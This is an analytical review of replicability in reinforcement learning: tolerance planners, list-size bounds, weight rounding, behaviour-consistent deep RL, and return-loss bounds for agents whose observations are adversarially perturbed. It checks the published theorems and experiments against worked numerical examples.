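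Keeping the list short gets harder as the number of quantities to estimate grows. Chen, Bastan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of List Replicability*, study a learner that tosses d coins and estimates each one's probability of heads to within ε. Earlier work proved that the shortest achievable list has d + 1 estimates. Rounding each estimate separately to a fixed grid gives a list of up to 2ᵈ, because every coin's probability may lie near a boundary between two grid points. Chen and colleagues prove that a list of d + 1 takes about d²/ε² tosses, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with d/ε² for ordinary estimation. For 100 coins, shortening the list from up to 2¹⁰⁰ entries to 101 therefore takes roughly 100 times as much data.

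### From near-ties to a tolerance

Reinforcement learning has the same problem wherever two actions are almost equally good. Zhang and colleagues describe a chain of H levels with one state and two actions at each level. Each action either moves the agent to the next level or ends in permanent failure, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only if it completes the chain. If the success probabilities of the two actions differ by e^(−H), identifying the better one takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with H. Without that many samples, a learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value effectively chooses at random at each level, so it can return any of 2^H policies. For H = 100, that is about 10³⁰ policies, all with almost the same return.

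Zhang and colleagues' planner avoids this by taking the first action, in a fixed order, whose value is within a tolerance r of the best. The learner draws r at random once, before planning, and uses it in every state and at every time step.

For example, suppose the first action in the order is 0.05 worse than the best action in state X and 0.12 worse in state Y, and the learner's estimates are accurate. With a tolerance below 0.05, the learner picks the best action in both states. With a tolerance between 0.05 and 0.12, it picks the first action in X and the best action in Y, and with a larger one it picks the first action in both. Only three of the four combinations can occur, and with H states of this kind, at most H + 1 of the 2^H can. The number is limited because all states share one tolerance. If the learner drew a separate tolerance for each state, every combination would be possible.

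### The proof with a generative model

The gap of an action in a given state and time step is the best achievable value minus the value of taking that action. In the steps below, *accurate everywhere* marks a step that needs good estimates at all states, and *counts states* marks a step whose result depends on the number of states.

1. The learner samples every action in every state at every time step, until the estimated next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε₀ in summed absolute value. *Accurate everywhere.*
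2. This error changes the expected future value by at most Hε₀ per time step, and the changes add up over H steps. Every estimated value is therefore within H²ε₀ of the true one, and every estimated gap is within 2H²ε₀. *Accurate everywhere.*
3. An action is acceptable if its estimated gap is at most r. If r is further than 2H²ε₀ from every true gap, estimation errors cannot change which actions are acceptable. The policy then depends only on the MDP and r. *Accurate everywhere.*
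4. There are at most SAH gaps, and each rules out an interval of tolerances of length 4H²ε₀. If r is uniform between 0 and R, it lands in one of these intervals with probability at most 4SAH³ε₀/R. *Counts states.*
5. Two tolerances outside these intervals give the same policy if no gap lies between them. The gaps divide the line into at most SAH + 1 pieces, so at most SAH + 1 policies can result. *Counts states.*

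The policy's return falls short of the best by at most 2H²ε₀ + rH. The first term comes from errors in the estimated model, and the second from the planner, which loses at most r at each of H steps. Neither term contains the number of states, but the bound still relies on step 1.

Keeping the loss below ε requires R to be of order ε/H, so step 4 requires ε₀ to be of order δε/(SAH⁴). Zhang and colleagues' proof uses R = ε/(5H) and ε₀ = δε/(20H³). This ε₀ is too large for step 4 because it doesn't account for the number of gaps. Dividing ε₀ by 2SAH fixes the proof, and the number of samples remains polynomial.

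Because of step 3, two runs that share r return the same policy with high probability, so the algorithm is also exactly replicable when the runs share a seed.

### Removing states that the agent rarely reaches

An agent without a generative model cannot do step 1, because some states are hard or impossible to reach. Zhang and colleagues' weakly list-replicable algorithm first runs an ordinary learning algorithm SH times, once for each pair of state and time step, with a reward only for being in that state at that time. Each run gives a policy that reaches its target about as often as any policy can. The learner follows this policy to estimate the probability of reaching the target and to sample transitions from there. If the estimated probability is at or below a threshold, the learner removes the state at that time step by changing its model so that the state leads only to permanent failure.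 It then applies the tolerance planner to the resulting model.

If the threshold were fixed, the learner might keep a state near it in one run and remove it in another, so the learner also draws the threshold at random. Raising the threshold can only remove more states, so the SH reaching probabilities allow at most SH + 1 different models (*counts states*). Each model gives at most SAH + 1 policies, so the weak list has at most (SH + 1)(SAH + 1) policies, which is of order S²AH².

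Removing states also reduces the return. At each of H time steps, the agent may be in any of up to S removed states, each with probability at most the threshold t, and it may lose up to H of return there. The total loss is at most H²St (*counts states*). For the discretized Hopper with H = 100, keeping this bound below 1 requires a threshold below 10⁻¹⁵. The learner would then need accurate transition probabilities even for states that the agent can reach only once in 10¹⁵ episodes.

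Zhang and colleagues' thresholds for this algorithm allow a loss of up to 3Sε/5, so they need to be smaller by another factor of about S. Even without that correction, the specified sample sizes total more than 10²⁹ transitions for a 5 by 5 grid with four moves, H = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1. The number of transitions is polynomial, but it is too large for anyone to run the algorithm with these settings.

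The argument for removing states also applies only to nominal return. In the corridor from the previous section, the learner would remove the room with two buttons, even though the worst-case return depends on what the agent does there.

### Keeping the whole training run on a list

The method above does not give a short strong list, because the ordinary learning algorithm inside it may follow a different sequence of policies in every run. The strong version instead builds its model one time step at a time. To reach a state at the next step, it uses the tolerance planner to plan a route through the part of the model it has already estimated. It then collects transitions, tests which states are reachable, and moves on.

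This makes the removals depend on each other, since removing a state early lowers the chance of reaching others later. Zhang and colleagues prove by induction that a higher threshold still removes every state that a lower one does. If this holds at all earlier steps, the higher threshold leaves no extra routes to any state at the current step, so the probability of reaching each state is no higher. So there are still at most SH + 1 models (*counts states*).

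For each model, the learner plans up to SH routes and one final policy, all with the same tolerance. These problems have at most 2S²AH² gaps in total, and so at most 2S²AH² + 1 traces (*counts states*). The size of the strong list is therefore of order S³AH³. Both planning and testing need accurate transition probabilities at every remaining state (*accurate everywhere*).

### How short a list can be

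Zhang and colleagues also prove that in some environments every weak list has at least

SA(H − ⌈log_A S⌉ − 3)/3

policies, where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up. The proof builds an environment out of slot machines. The agent can wait at the start for a chosen number of steps, then follow a branching path to one of S/3 states and choose one of A actions there. Each combination of waiting time, state and action leads to a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability, so finding a good policy amounts to finding a good machine. An earlier result says that with k machines no list can have fewer than k entries, even with unlimited data.

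The table gives these bounds for the 5 by 5 grid with H = 10, and for Taxi and the discretized Hopper with H = 100.

| Number of policies or traces | Grid | Taxi | Discretized Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound in the hardest environment of this size | 134 | 93,000 | 8 × 10¹³ |
| Generative model, at most | 1,001 | 300,001 | 2.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Exploring, weak list, at most | 251,251 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
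| Exploring, strong list, at most | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5.4 × 10⁴⁰ |

For the grid, even the longest of these lists is tiny compared with the roughly 10¹⁵⁰ deterministic policies that may depend on time. For Hopper, a list of 2.7 × 10¹⁴ policies gives almost no indication of whether two training runs will agree. With a generative model, the planner's list is about three times as long as the lower bound, so a better algorithm could not shorten it much.

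However, the lower bound applies only if ε is at most 1/(2SAH) and δ is at most 1/(SAH + 1). For the grid, that means finding a policy within 0.0005 of the best return. For Hopper, ε would have to be below 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The theorem does not rule out much shorter lists at practical accuracies.

### The chain and gridworld experiments

Zhang and colleagues test the planner on a chain with H = 8, where action 0 succeeds with probability 0.52 at every level and action 1 with probability 0.48. In each of 500 runs, the learner draws 40 new samples for each action at each level and then plans. Choosing the highest estimate produced 168 distinct policies out of a possible 256. With a tolerance of 0.005 the number fell to 57, and with 0.03 to 12. Zhang and colleagues compare these figures with their bound, which is 129 for eight states, two actions and eight levels.

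The planner clearly reduces the variety of policies, but the experiment does not test the theorem. With 40 samples, the summed error in the estimated probabilities is typically about 0.13, which makes the margin 2H²ε₀ in step 3 about 16. No gap can exceed 1, so no tolerance satisfies the condition. The experiment also fixes each tolerance instead of drawing it at random.

The order of the actions also helps. Action 0 is better at every level and comes first, so a planner with perfect estimates would return the optimal policy at any tolerance. If action 1 came first, a planner with perfect estimates and a tolerance of 0.03 would choose it at the first seven levels and lose 43 percent of the best return, although repeated runs would still agree perfectly.

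A tolerance of 0.03 is very large here, because the probability of getting through all eight levels is only 0.52⁸, or about 0.005. At the first level, the planner would accept an action that always fails. The general bound on the loss, rH, is 0.24, about 45 times the best possible return. The experiment counts policies and does not measure their return, so it can't show how much the extra agreement reduces return.

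In the second experiment, the agent crosses a 5 by 5 grid from one corner to the opposite one by moving right or up. Each move succeeds with a probability close to 0.5 and otherwise ends the attempt, and the slightly better direction alternates from cell to cell. The number of distinct policies over 500 runs fell steadily as the tolerance rose:

| Tolerance | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0035 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
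|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct policies | 465 | 442 | 415 | 362 | 290 | 160 | 56 |

Zhang and colleagues also counted the action sequences that the learned policies follow from start to goal. Choosing the highest estimate produced 64 sequences, and the most common one accounted for 9.2 percent of runs. A tolerance of 0.02 produced five, and the most common one accounted for 89 percent. Many of the 56 policies therefore differ only in cells the agent doesn't visit on a successful crossing. This suggests that counting whole policies can exaggerate how differently two agents behave.

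The tolerance of 0.02 is again large compared with the best return, which is around 0.005 because crossing the grid takes eight successful moves. The planner should therefore go right from the starting corner almost regardless of the data, since right comes first in the order.

### What replicability costs in data

The known data requirements for exact replicability have fallen quickly since 2023. Eaton and colleagues' first algorithm uses a generative model and rounds each estimated value to the nearest point on a grid that the shared seed positions at random. Two estimates of the same value round differently only if a rounding boundary falls between them. Because there are SA values to round, the probability of this must be no more than about ρ/(SA) for each value (*counts states*). This takes (SA)² times as many samples per state-action pair, or on the order of S³A³ in total.

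The paper's second algorithm explores without a generative model. It is based on R-max, which assumes the maximum reward for any state-action pair not yet visited enough. The algorithm randomly draws the number of visits that counts as enough, so that two runs with the same seed usually classify the same pairs as visited enough. The proof relies on the learned model staying identical in both runs throughout training. The bound on the number of transitions is of order S⁷A⁷H⁶/(ρ²ε⁵), plus a term that grows more slowly with S and A.

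*From Generative to Episodic* (Hopkins, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of transitions needed for exploration to S²A/(ρ²ε²) times a power of H. Only the set of states that exploration selects has to be replicable, not the exploration itself. The learner can leave out states that no policy reaches with probability above about ε/(SH²) (*counts states*). It then draws the actions for all remaining states jointly, favouring actions with higher estimates, and uses the shared seed so that two runs with similar estimates usually draw the same actions. No efficient implementation of this algorithm is known, but there is one for a variant that needs about S³A transitions.

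The next table leaves out every factor except those in S and A.

| Method | Growth | Taxi | Discretized Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | SA | 3,000 | 2.7 × 10¹² |
| Approximate, generative model (Karbasi and colleagues) | SA | 3,000 | 2.7 × 10¹² |
| Exact, exploring (Hopkins and colleagues) | S²A | 1.5 million | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| Exact, exploring, efficient (Hopkins and colleagues) | S³A | 750 million | 2.7 × 10³⁴ |
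| Exact, generative model (Eaton and colleagues) | S³A³ | 2.7 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10³⁷ |
| Exact, exploring (Eaton and colleagues) | S⁷A⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 10⁸⁷ |

The dependence on the number of states, S, cannot be improved further for exact replicability. Hopkins and colleagues prove that any exactly replicable learner that explores needs at least on the order of S² transitions, ignoring H, ρ, ε and logarithms, whereas ordinary learning needs only on the order of S. Their bounds are meant for horizons H much smaller than S.

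Approximate replicability avoids the extra overhead because the learner doesn't have to commit to one of several nearly equal actions. Karbasi and colleagues estimate the action values with an ordinary algorithm, then choose each action with probability proportional to exp(λQ), where Q is the action's estimated value. They set λ to log A divided by the permitted loss in estimated value at each choice, where A is the number of actions. If there are two equally good actions, the estimates may be off by 0.01, and the permitted loss is 0.1, the probability of choosing the first action stays between 0.465 and 0.535 in every run. A learner that picks the highest estimate may switch from one action to the other between runs.

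Their guarantee still covers the largest difference over all states, so it needs accurate values at every state (*accurate everywhere*). A neural network could supply the estimates for this rule or for the tolerance planner, but a small average error would not be enough for either proof.

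## Keeping learned policies consistent across training runs at scale

Even with a generative model, the tolerance planner of Zhang and colleagues can return up to SAH + 1 different policies. This bound still holds with image inputs, but it is so large that every training run could return a different policy.

The planner's proof also fails when states are continuous. The proof needs a tolerance that isn't close to any gap, where a gap is the loss from taking a given action instead of the best one. Gaps usually change smoothly from one state to the next, so a tolerance within their range equals the gap in some state. Near that state, a tiny estimation error determines whether the planner accepts the action. Two runs then disagree in some states unless their value estimates are exactly the same.

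A useful bound would have to depend on something other than the number of states, such as the number of quantities the learner estimates. If values are linear in d features, d weights per time step determine the action in every state, so two runs that learn the same dH weights over H time steps choose the same actions in every state. Alternatively, researchers can stop requiring identical policies and measure how much policies differ, on average, in the states that trained agents visit.

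### Rounding the weights of a linear model

In *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) make the weights themselves identical across two training runs. They assume a linear MDP with known features and, as in their tabular work, let the runs share a random seed but not data.

Each run rounds its estimated weights to a randomly placed grid, as the tabular algorithm does with values. Suppose two runs estimate a weight as 0.512 and 0.518, and the grid's intervals are 0.1 wide. A boundary falls between the estimates with probability 0.06. With ten such weights, the runs differ in at least one about 46 percent of the time. Collecting 100 times as much data would bring the estimates about ten times closer and cut this rate to about 6 percent. Wider intervals would also help, but they reduce accuracy, because rounding d weights to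 intervals of width α can move the weight vector by √d·α/2.

Estimates from different runs have to be close before rounding, which ordinary least squares doesn't ensure. If two features are equal in all the data, only the sum of their weights matters, so weights of 3 and −1 fit as well as 1 and 1. Eaton and colleagues use ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weight vector. The loss then has a single minimum, and two runs with similar data have similar minima. This holds even if the true values are not linear, although linearity is needed for the policy to be good.

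With a generative model, the algorithm samples transitions from a core set of k state-action pairs whose features can be combined to give those of any other pair. It works backwards from the last time step, fitting and rounding the weights at each. When δ, the permitted probability of a poor policy, is small compared with ρ, the number of transitions is of order

d⁶k³H²³ / (ε⁸ρ²),

leaving out logarithms. The core set needs at least d pairs, so d = H = 10 gives a leading factor of at least 10³². In a table, d and k are both at least SA, and the bound grows at least as fast as (SA)⁹. The tabular algorithm from 2023 needs only (SA)³.

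### An exploration bound with a factor of 10¹¹⁸

In each round of the exploring version, the agent collects a batch of episodes with a fixed policy, refits its weights and adds a bonus to the value of actions whose features are rare in the data. The bonus depends on a d by d matrix of averaged products of features, which the algorithm also rounds. If two runs have used the same policies so far, their new data come from the same distribution, so rounding probably gives them the same next policy. If their policies differ even once, the runs collect data from different distributions and this argument no longer applies.

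The algorithm returns the policies from all rounds, and their average return is within ε of the best. The number of episodes is of order

d⁵⁶H⁶² / (ε⁴⁴ρ²),

again without logarithms. With d = H = 10, the leading factor is 10¹¹⁸. Setting ε and ρ to 0.1 raises it to 10¹⁶⁴. The non-replicable algorithm of Jin and colleagues, on which this one builds, has a leading factor of d³H⁴, or 10⁷. Even the 2023 tabular algorithm has a smaller one for the discretized Hopper, about 10⁹³ at H = 10, so on paper ten features are harder than 2.7 trillion table entries.

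The large exponents come from several steps of the proof that multiply together:

- The number of rounds, T, is of order d³H⁴/(λε²).
- The permitted disagreement ρ has to cover 2H rounding steps in every round. Each step gets a share of about ρ/(HT), and because the data requirement grows with the inverse square of that share, it rises by a factor of H²T².
- The feature matrix is a sum over all rounds so far, which adds another factor of T to each batch. There are T batches, so T enters to the fourth power.
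- Rounding all d² entries of the matrix costs a factor of d⁸. The theorem for this step states d³, but its proof arrives at d⁸.
- The bonus uses the inverse of the matrix, so small errors in the matrix can become large ones in the bonus. The permitted error is of order (ελ/(dH²))², and the data requirement grows with its inverse square, which contributes d⁴H⁸/(ε⁴λ⁴).

The product is d²⁴H²⁶/(ε¹²λ⁸ρ²). A penalty λ proportional to (ε/d)⁴ would account for the remaining powers of d and ε.

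These exponents probably reflect the proof more than the difficulty of the problem. The proof assumes the worst case at each step and adds up the failure probabilities of all steps as if the failures never overlapped. Hopkins and colleagues have already reduced the tabular exponents sharply, and Eaton and colleagues ask whether a similar approach would work for linear MDPs.

### Rounding in CartPole and two Atari games

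Eaton and colleagues report that their methods need far less data in practice. Their evidence is a CartPole experiment with a fixed data set. They describe each state with random Fourier features, a standard way to turn a few numbers into many wave-shaped features. They run five rounds of fitted Q-iteration with ridge regression, then round the weights to intervals of width 0.2. They repeat the procedure 100 times, each time training on a random subset of the data, and measure replicability as the share of runs that return the most common weight vector.

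A fraction of the data was enough for the runs to agree, and agreement coincided with high return. Changing λ made little difference, which the experimenters attribute to a few weights being much larger than the rest. The task is much easier than the one in the exploration theorem, since the agent doesn't explore, there are five rounds instead of T, and the experimenters choose the interval width without having to guarantee any accuracy. The subsets also come from one data set, so two random halves share about half of their transitions, which makes agreement easier than with independent data.

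For MsPacman and Breakout, Eaton and colleagues train neural networks for 10 million steps with PQN, a recent form of deep Q-learning. They round the network's estimated action values, not its weights, to multiples of 0.4. They compare 15 runs each of plain PQN, PQN with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), PQN with rounding, and PQN with both. To measure agreement, they feed pairs of trained networks the same recorded expert games and count how often both choose the same action.

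Weight decay alone did not produce high agreement in either game. Rounding increased agreement, but in Breakout the runs with rounding alone often agreed on bad actions and had low returns. With both weight decay and rounding, agreement remained higher than for plain PQN, and returns were within plain PQN's normal variation.

Rounding can make runs agree by creating ties. Values of 1.05 and 1.10 both become 1.2, and if the software breaks ties by taking the first action, as is common, every run with similar estimates chooses the same action. If all the values in a state fall in one interval, the agent takes the first action even if it is a bad one, which may have happened in Breakout. Eaton and colleagues point out that the actions in these games often have nearly equal values, which makes an ordinary learner's choice sensitive to noise and also makes ties frequent.

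The grid in these tests is fixed, so the argument for randomised rounding doesn't apply. A value of 1.39 always rounds to 1.2 and 1.41 to 1.6, whereas a randomly placed grid would usually round them to the same value. The tests are harder than the theorem in one respect, because the runs use different seeds. They also measure agreement on states that experts visit, not those the trained agents reach. Runs that agree in most individual states can still play very different games. If two runs agree in 95 percent of states and their disagreements are independent, they make 100 identical choices in a row less than 1 percent of the time.

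### The tolerance planner in deep learners

Zhang and colleagues add their planner to existing learning algorithms by changing how the agent picks an action, and set the tolerance by hand.

| Environment | Learner | Tolerances | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | DQN | 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 | 25 or 50 (they give both figures) |
| Acrobot | Double DQN | 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 25 |
| MountainCar | Table with 20 × 20 cells | 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.02 | 25 |
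| NameThisGame | BTR | 0.4, shrinking towards 0 | 5 |

In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-link arm, and in MountainCar it drives an underpowered car up a hill. NameThisGame is an Atari game, and BTR ("Beyond The Rainbow") is a recent deep reinforcement learning algorithm for such games. In the three smaller environments, the researchers test each policy over 100 episodes at regular intervals during training. They find that a larger tolerance makes performance more stable but worse, and recommend a value that balances the two.

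These experiments don't test the theorem, which limits the number of distinct policies. Zhang and colleagues measure average return and its standard deviation across runs, and neither determines how many distinct policies the runs produced. A hundred different CartPole policies can all reach the maximum score of 500. Low variation in return can also reflect consistent failure, since an agent that always pushes left drops the pole almost immediately in every run. Comparing the trained agents' actions on a common set of states, as Eaton and colleagues do, would have measured agreement directly.

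In NameThisGame, the planner raised the score by more than 10 percent. The tolerance shrinks by 2 percent every 5,000 training steps, so it falls below 0.001 after about 1.5 million steps, and by the end the agent takes the action with the highest value. Any benefit must therefore come from how the planner changes learning early on, not from how it handles near-ties in the final policy. The formula that Zhang and colleagues print for this test also picks the highest-valued action among the acceptable ones. This is the highest-valued action overall at any tolerance, so the formula is presumably a misprint. With five runs of one game, the result is at most a hint that the planner can help learning.

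### When the features are learned

The linear theorems assume that both runs start with the same features, but a neural network learns its own. Eaton and colleagues leave open the problem of learning features replicably.

The simplest version of the problem is the low-rank MDP. As in a linear MDP, the transition probabilities are inner products of two sets of features, but the learner doesn't know either set. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of sample-complexity results, lists algorithms that learn such features with a number of samples polynomial in the rank, the horizon and 1/ε. These algorithms guarantee only good return, so two runs can both meet the guarantee and still learn different features.

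Rounding can't simply be added afterwards, because the features are not unique. Rotating both sets of features in the same way leaves every transition probability unchanged. Two runs could therefore learn the same dynamics perfectly but have different weights, which would still differ after rounding. Neural networks have a similar problem, because the units in a hidden layer of 64 can be reordered in about 10⁸⁹ ways without changing the output. Comparing networks weight by weight therefore makes little sense.

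Rounding the outputs avoids this problem but brings back the one with continuous states. An output that varies smoothly crosses a rounding boundary in some state, and two networks with slightly different outputs cross it in different states. Independently trained networks therefore can't be expected to agree exactly in every state. They may still be able to agree in most of the states that matter, but no theorem gives the amount of data required.

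### Continuous actions

A robot's motors accept any torque within a range, so two runs will almost never choose exactly the same one. The tolerance planner also needs an ordered list of actions to go through. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti et al., 2026) therefore defines consistency as having similar policies instead of identical ones. It compares the action distributions of two independently trained policies in each state, then averages the divergence over the states that the algorithm's own policies visit. This measure doesn't depend on the number of states, and the runs don't have to share a seed. The paper also requires a high return, which rules out algorithms that ignore their data.

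Their method uses randomised policies in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/α), the same rule that Karbasi and colleagues use in the tabular setting. A higher temperature α makes the probabilities more even. Suppose one run values two actions at 1.0 and 0.9, and another values them at 0.9 and 1.0. If each run always took its highest-valued action, the two would make opposite choices. With randomised policies at α = 1, they choose the first action with probabilities 0.525 and 0.475 respectively, so they behave almost the same.

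For a finite number of actions, Hussing and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies in a state is at most 2κ if both runs use a temperature of at least

(largest difference between their action values in that state) / κ.

The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of an action has two parts. One is the difference in the action's value divided by α, and the other comes from the sums that make the probabilities add up to 1. Neither part exceeds κ. In the example, κ is 0.1, so the bound is 0.2, and the actual divergence is about 0.005. If both runs keep using this shared temperature in exact value updates, their estimates provably converge. The temperature can then fall, and the values end up close to the best achievable.

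But a run can't compute this temperature without the other run's values, so Hussing and colleagues substitute the disagreement between two critics trained within the same run. In each state, their algorithm, QED, samples eight actions, summarises the differences between the critics' values with more weight on larger differences, and sets the temperature in proportion to the result. Across 18 tasks, early disagreement between the critics predicted disagreement between runs well (R² = 0.77). This identifies tasks with inconsistent values but doesn't show which states have them. The two critics also learn from the same data, so they can share an error that another run doesn't make. And each run computes its own temperature, so the theorem's assumption that the runs share one doesn't hold.

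Raising the temperature can also make the policy worse, as Hussing and colleagues show in a problem with one state and rewards that peak at actions −2 and 2. The training data contain only actions between −3 and 0. At a fixed temperature of 0.1, the agent learns to act near −2. At 0.15, it tries a wider range of actions, the network overestimates values where it has no data, and the policy drifts away from both peaks. They therefore add QED to two learners that already limit such errors. One is a version of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous control. The other is MAD-SAC, which also trains its critics on transitions generated by a learned model.

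The main experiment covers 18 simulated control tasks, with ten runs per method and 2 million steps per run. QED reduced the KL divergence between runs by about two orders of magnitude, and with a well-chosen setting it did so without lowering return. At the strongest setting, return fell by about 5 percent with MAD-SAC and by more than 10 percent with SAC. QED also narrowed the uncertainty in return by up to half for MAD-SAC, but not for SAC, where some runs became unstable and failed. A fixed high temperature also made policies more similar, but at the lowest divergence its average return was about 7 percent below QED's.

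The KL figures may exaggerate the change in behaviour. If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation, making it ten times larger divides the divergence by 100, even if the means don't change. The experiment also measures divergence before the network squashes its outputs into the permitted range. With a standard deviation of 0.1, means of 3 and 6 give a divergence of 450, but after squashing they become torques of 0.995 and 1.000. The distance between the trained policies' actions is better evidence, and Hussing and colleagues find that QED greatly reduces it over 100-step episodes. In a running task with a two-legged cheetah, three ordinary MAD-SAC runs began with a small hop, a walk and a medium hop, while all three QED runs began with a wide jump.

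In tasks with many joints, the divergence often stayed above 1, which Hussing and colleagues regard as an important threshold for similar behaviour over many steps. QED also slows learning because the temperature stays high until the critics' value estimates agree, which can take a long time.

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of how differences between training runs can be useful. In simulation, some robot policies learned to turn a peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again, which requires timing that often fails on a real robot. The researchers trained several policies with different seeds and kept the one that succeeded most often when they added noise to its actions, because success on this test correlated well with real-world performance. If every run had learned to drop the peg, they would have had no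 better policy to choose.

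## Bounding the loss of return by how similar policies are

If two policies choose nearly the same actions, they should earn nearly the same return. An agent with corrupted observations in effect follows a slightly different policy from the one it learned, and an agent in a new environment may have to copy its actions from an old environment. Researchers have proved bounds on the loss of return in both cases that depend on the distance between policies and on the discount factor, but not on the number of states. These bounds still hold when the policy is a neural network, so only their numerical values need checking.

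### Decisions under corrupted observations

In a state-adversarial MDP (Zhang et al., 2020), an adversary picks the agent's observation from the permitted set B(s).

For a fixed policy π, the theory resembles that of robust MDPs. The adversary faces an MDP of its own, in which it chooses observations and earns whatever the agent loses. The update

(LV)(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

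is a contraction with factor γ, so with a table, repeated updates find the policy's exact worst-case value.

Finding the best policy is harder, and one may not exist. In an example by Zhang and colleagues with γ = 0.99, the adversary can make any of the three states look like any other. Action 2 earns a reward of 1 in the first state, and action 1 does so in the other two. The policy that is optimal without an adversary is worth 100 in every state, but with the adversary it is worth 0. Choosing actions at random is worth 50 in every state. Always taking action 1 is worth 100 in the second and third states and 0 in the first. No policy that uses only the current observation does at least as well in every state as both the random policy and the policy that always takes action 1.

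Giving the agent memory can help. In the gridworld where an adversary drives the agent into a trap, Zhang and colleagues (2021) computed a policy with eight memory states that almost cancels the effect of that particular adversary. However, the kind of solver they used works only for fairly simple environments.

### The bound and its constant

Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities in any state and at any observation the adversary may show there. The theorem from 2020 limits the loss of return in every state to αD, where

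α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max

and R_max is the largest absolute reward. For γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 R_max. But every return lies between −100 R_max and 100 R_max, so no adversary can cost the agent more than 200 R_max. The bound improves on this trivial limit only if D is below about 0.0101.

The printed constant is also slightly too small. The proof uses a theorem from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) that compares the returns of any two policies, but the proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one of the theorem's terms. With that factor restored, α is 2R_max/(1 − γ)², or 20,000 R_max at γ = 0.99, and the bound is tighter than the trivial one only if D < 1 − γ.

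An example shows that the larger constant is necessary. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step on a narrow path, and one wrong action drops it into a pit, where it earns −1 on that step and every later one. The agent never errs when it sees the true state, but the adversary can make it err with probability D at each step. The loss is exactly 2D/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γD)). With γ = 0.5 and D = 0.01, this is 0.079, which exceeds the printed formula's bound of 0.060. The next table uses γ = 0.99.

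| Distance D | Corrected bound | Loss in the pit example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 18.2 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 100.5 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 183.5 |

For small D, nobody can improve the constant without assuming something about the environment. At γ = 0.99, the return depends mostly on the next hundred or so decisions, and an agent that errs once in a hundred steps will probably err in at least one of them.

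If the policy draws a torque from a normal distribution, a distance of 0.01 lets the mean move by only 2.5 percent of the standard deviation. Because D is a maximum over all states, a useful policy may be unable to meet this limit. In the Hopper tests, the adversary can change each normalised number in the observation by 0.075, so 40 such changes can lead from one posture to another that differs by at most 3 in each number. If the points in between count as states, an agent that acts completely differently in the two postures must have a D of at least 1/40, or 0.025, which is above the limit of 0.01.

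A DQN agent always takes the action with the highest value, so the distance between two observations is 0 if it takes the same action for both and 1 otherwise. Changing pixels one brightness level at a time can turn any image into any other. So unless the agent takes the same action for every image, some one-level change must switch its action. D is then 1 over the set of all images, and the bound is a hundred times the trivial one.

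### From the bound to a training penalty

Zhang and colleagues turned the bound into a penalty on how much the policy changes within B(s). They replaced the maximum over all states with a sum over states visited in training, and set the penalty's weight by trial rather than from the theorem. For PPO, a standard method that trains a randomised policy directly, the penalty is the squared change in the mean action, scaled by the policy's variance. For DQN, the penalty applies when perturbing the image brings another action's value close to or above that of the action chosen for the original image.

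Either penalty requires finding the worst observation in B(s), which is itself an optimisation problem. A noisy gradient search may miss it. Convex relaxation instead computes an upper limit on how far the network's output can move. It can also certify an action by proving that no permitted perturbation changes the agent's choice in that frame.

The following scores are for ordinary agents and for agents trained with the penalty computed by convex relaxation. The first three tasks use robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The Atari adversary can change each pixel by one level out of 255.

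| Task | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Penalised, no attack | Penalised, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 733 | 3,704 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,487 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,401 | 4,690 |
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 |

Simply training on attacked observations worked badly. A Hopper agent that was attacked during half of its training steps scored only 174 even when tested without an attack. A likely reason, given in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that perturbations compound along a trajectory, so an attack that is too strong can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent nothing to learn from.

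In Pong and Freeway, the relaxation certified the action in every frame of the test episodes. This guarantees the return without any constant, because if the first action can't change, the game reaches the same second state, where the action can't change either, and so on. In BankHeist, it certified 98.4 percent of actions, but if the uncertified frames were scattered at random, a run of 100 frames would be fully certified only about 20 percent of the time. In RoadRunner, it certified 47.5 percent, although the attacks tried there did not lower the score. Zhang and colleagues consider a certified return impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks.

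### Stronger attacks

The attacks in these tests choose each perturbation without learning from its long-term effect. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to solve the adversary's own MDP. Its attacks lowered the scores of penalised PPO agents further:

| Task | No attack | Best earlier attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 | 3,668 | 2,908 |
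| Ant | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 |

Ordinary agents did much worse. Earlier attacks left the Ant and HalfCheetah robots with small positive scores, but the learned attack made them run backwards and score below zero.

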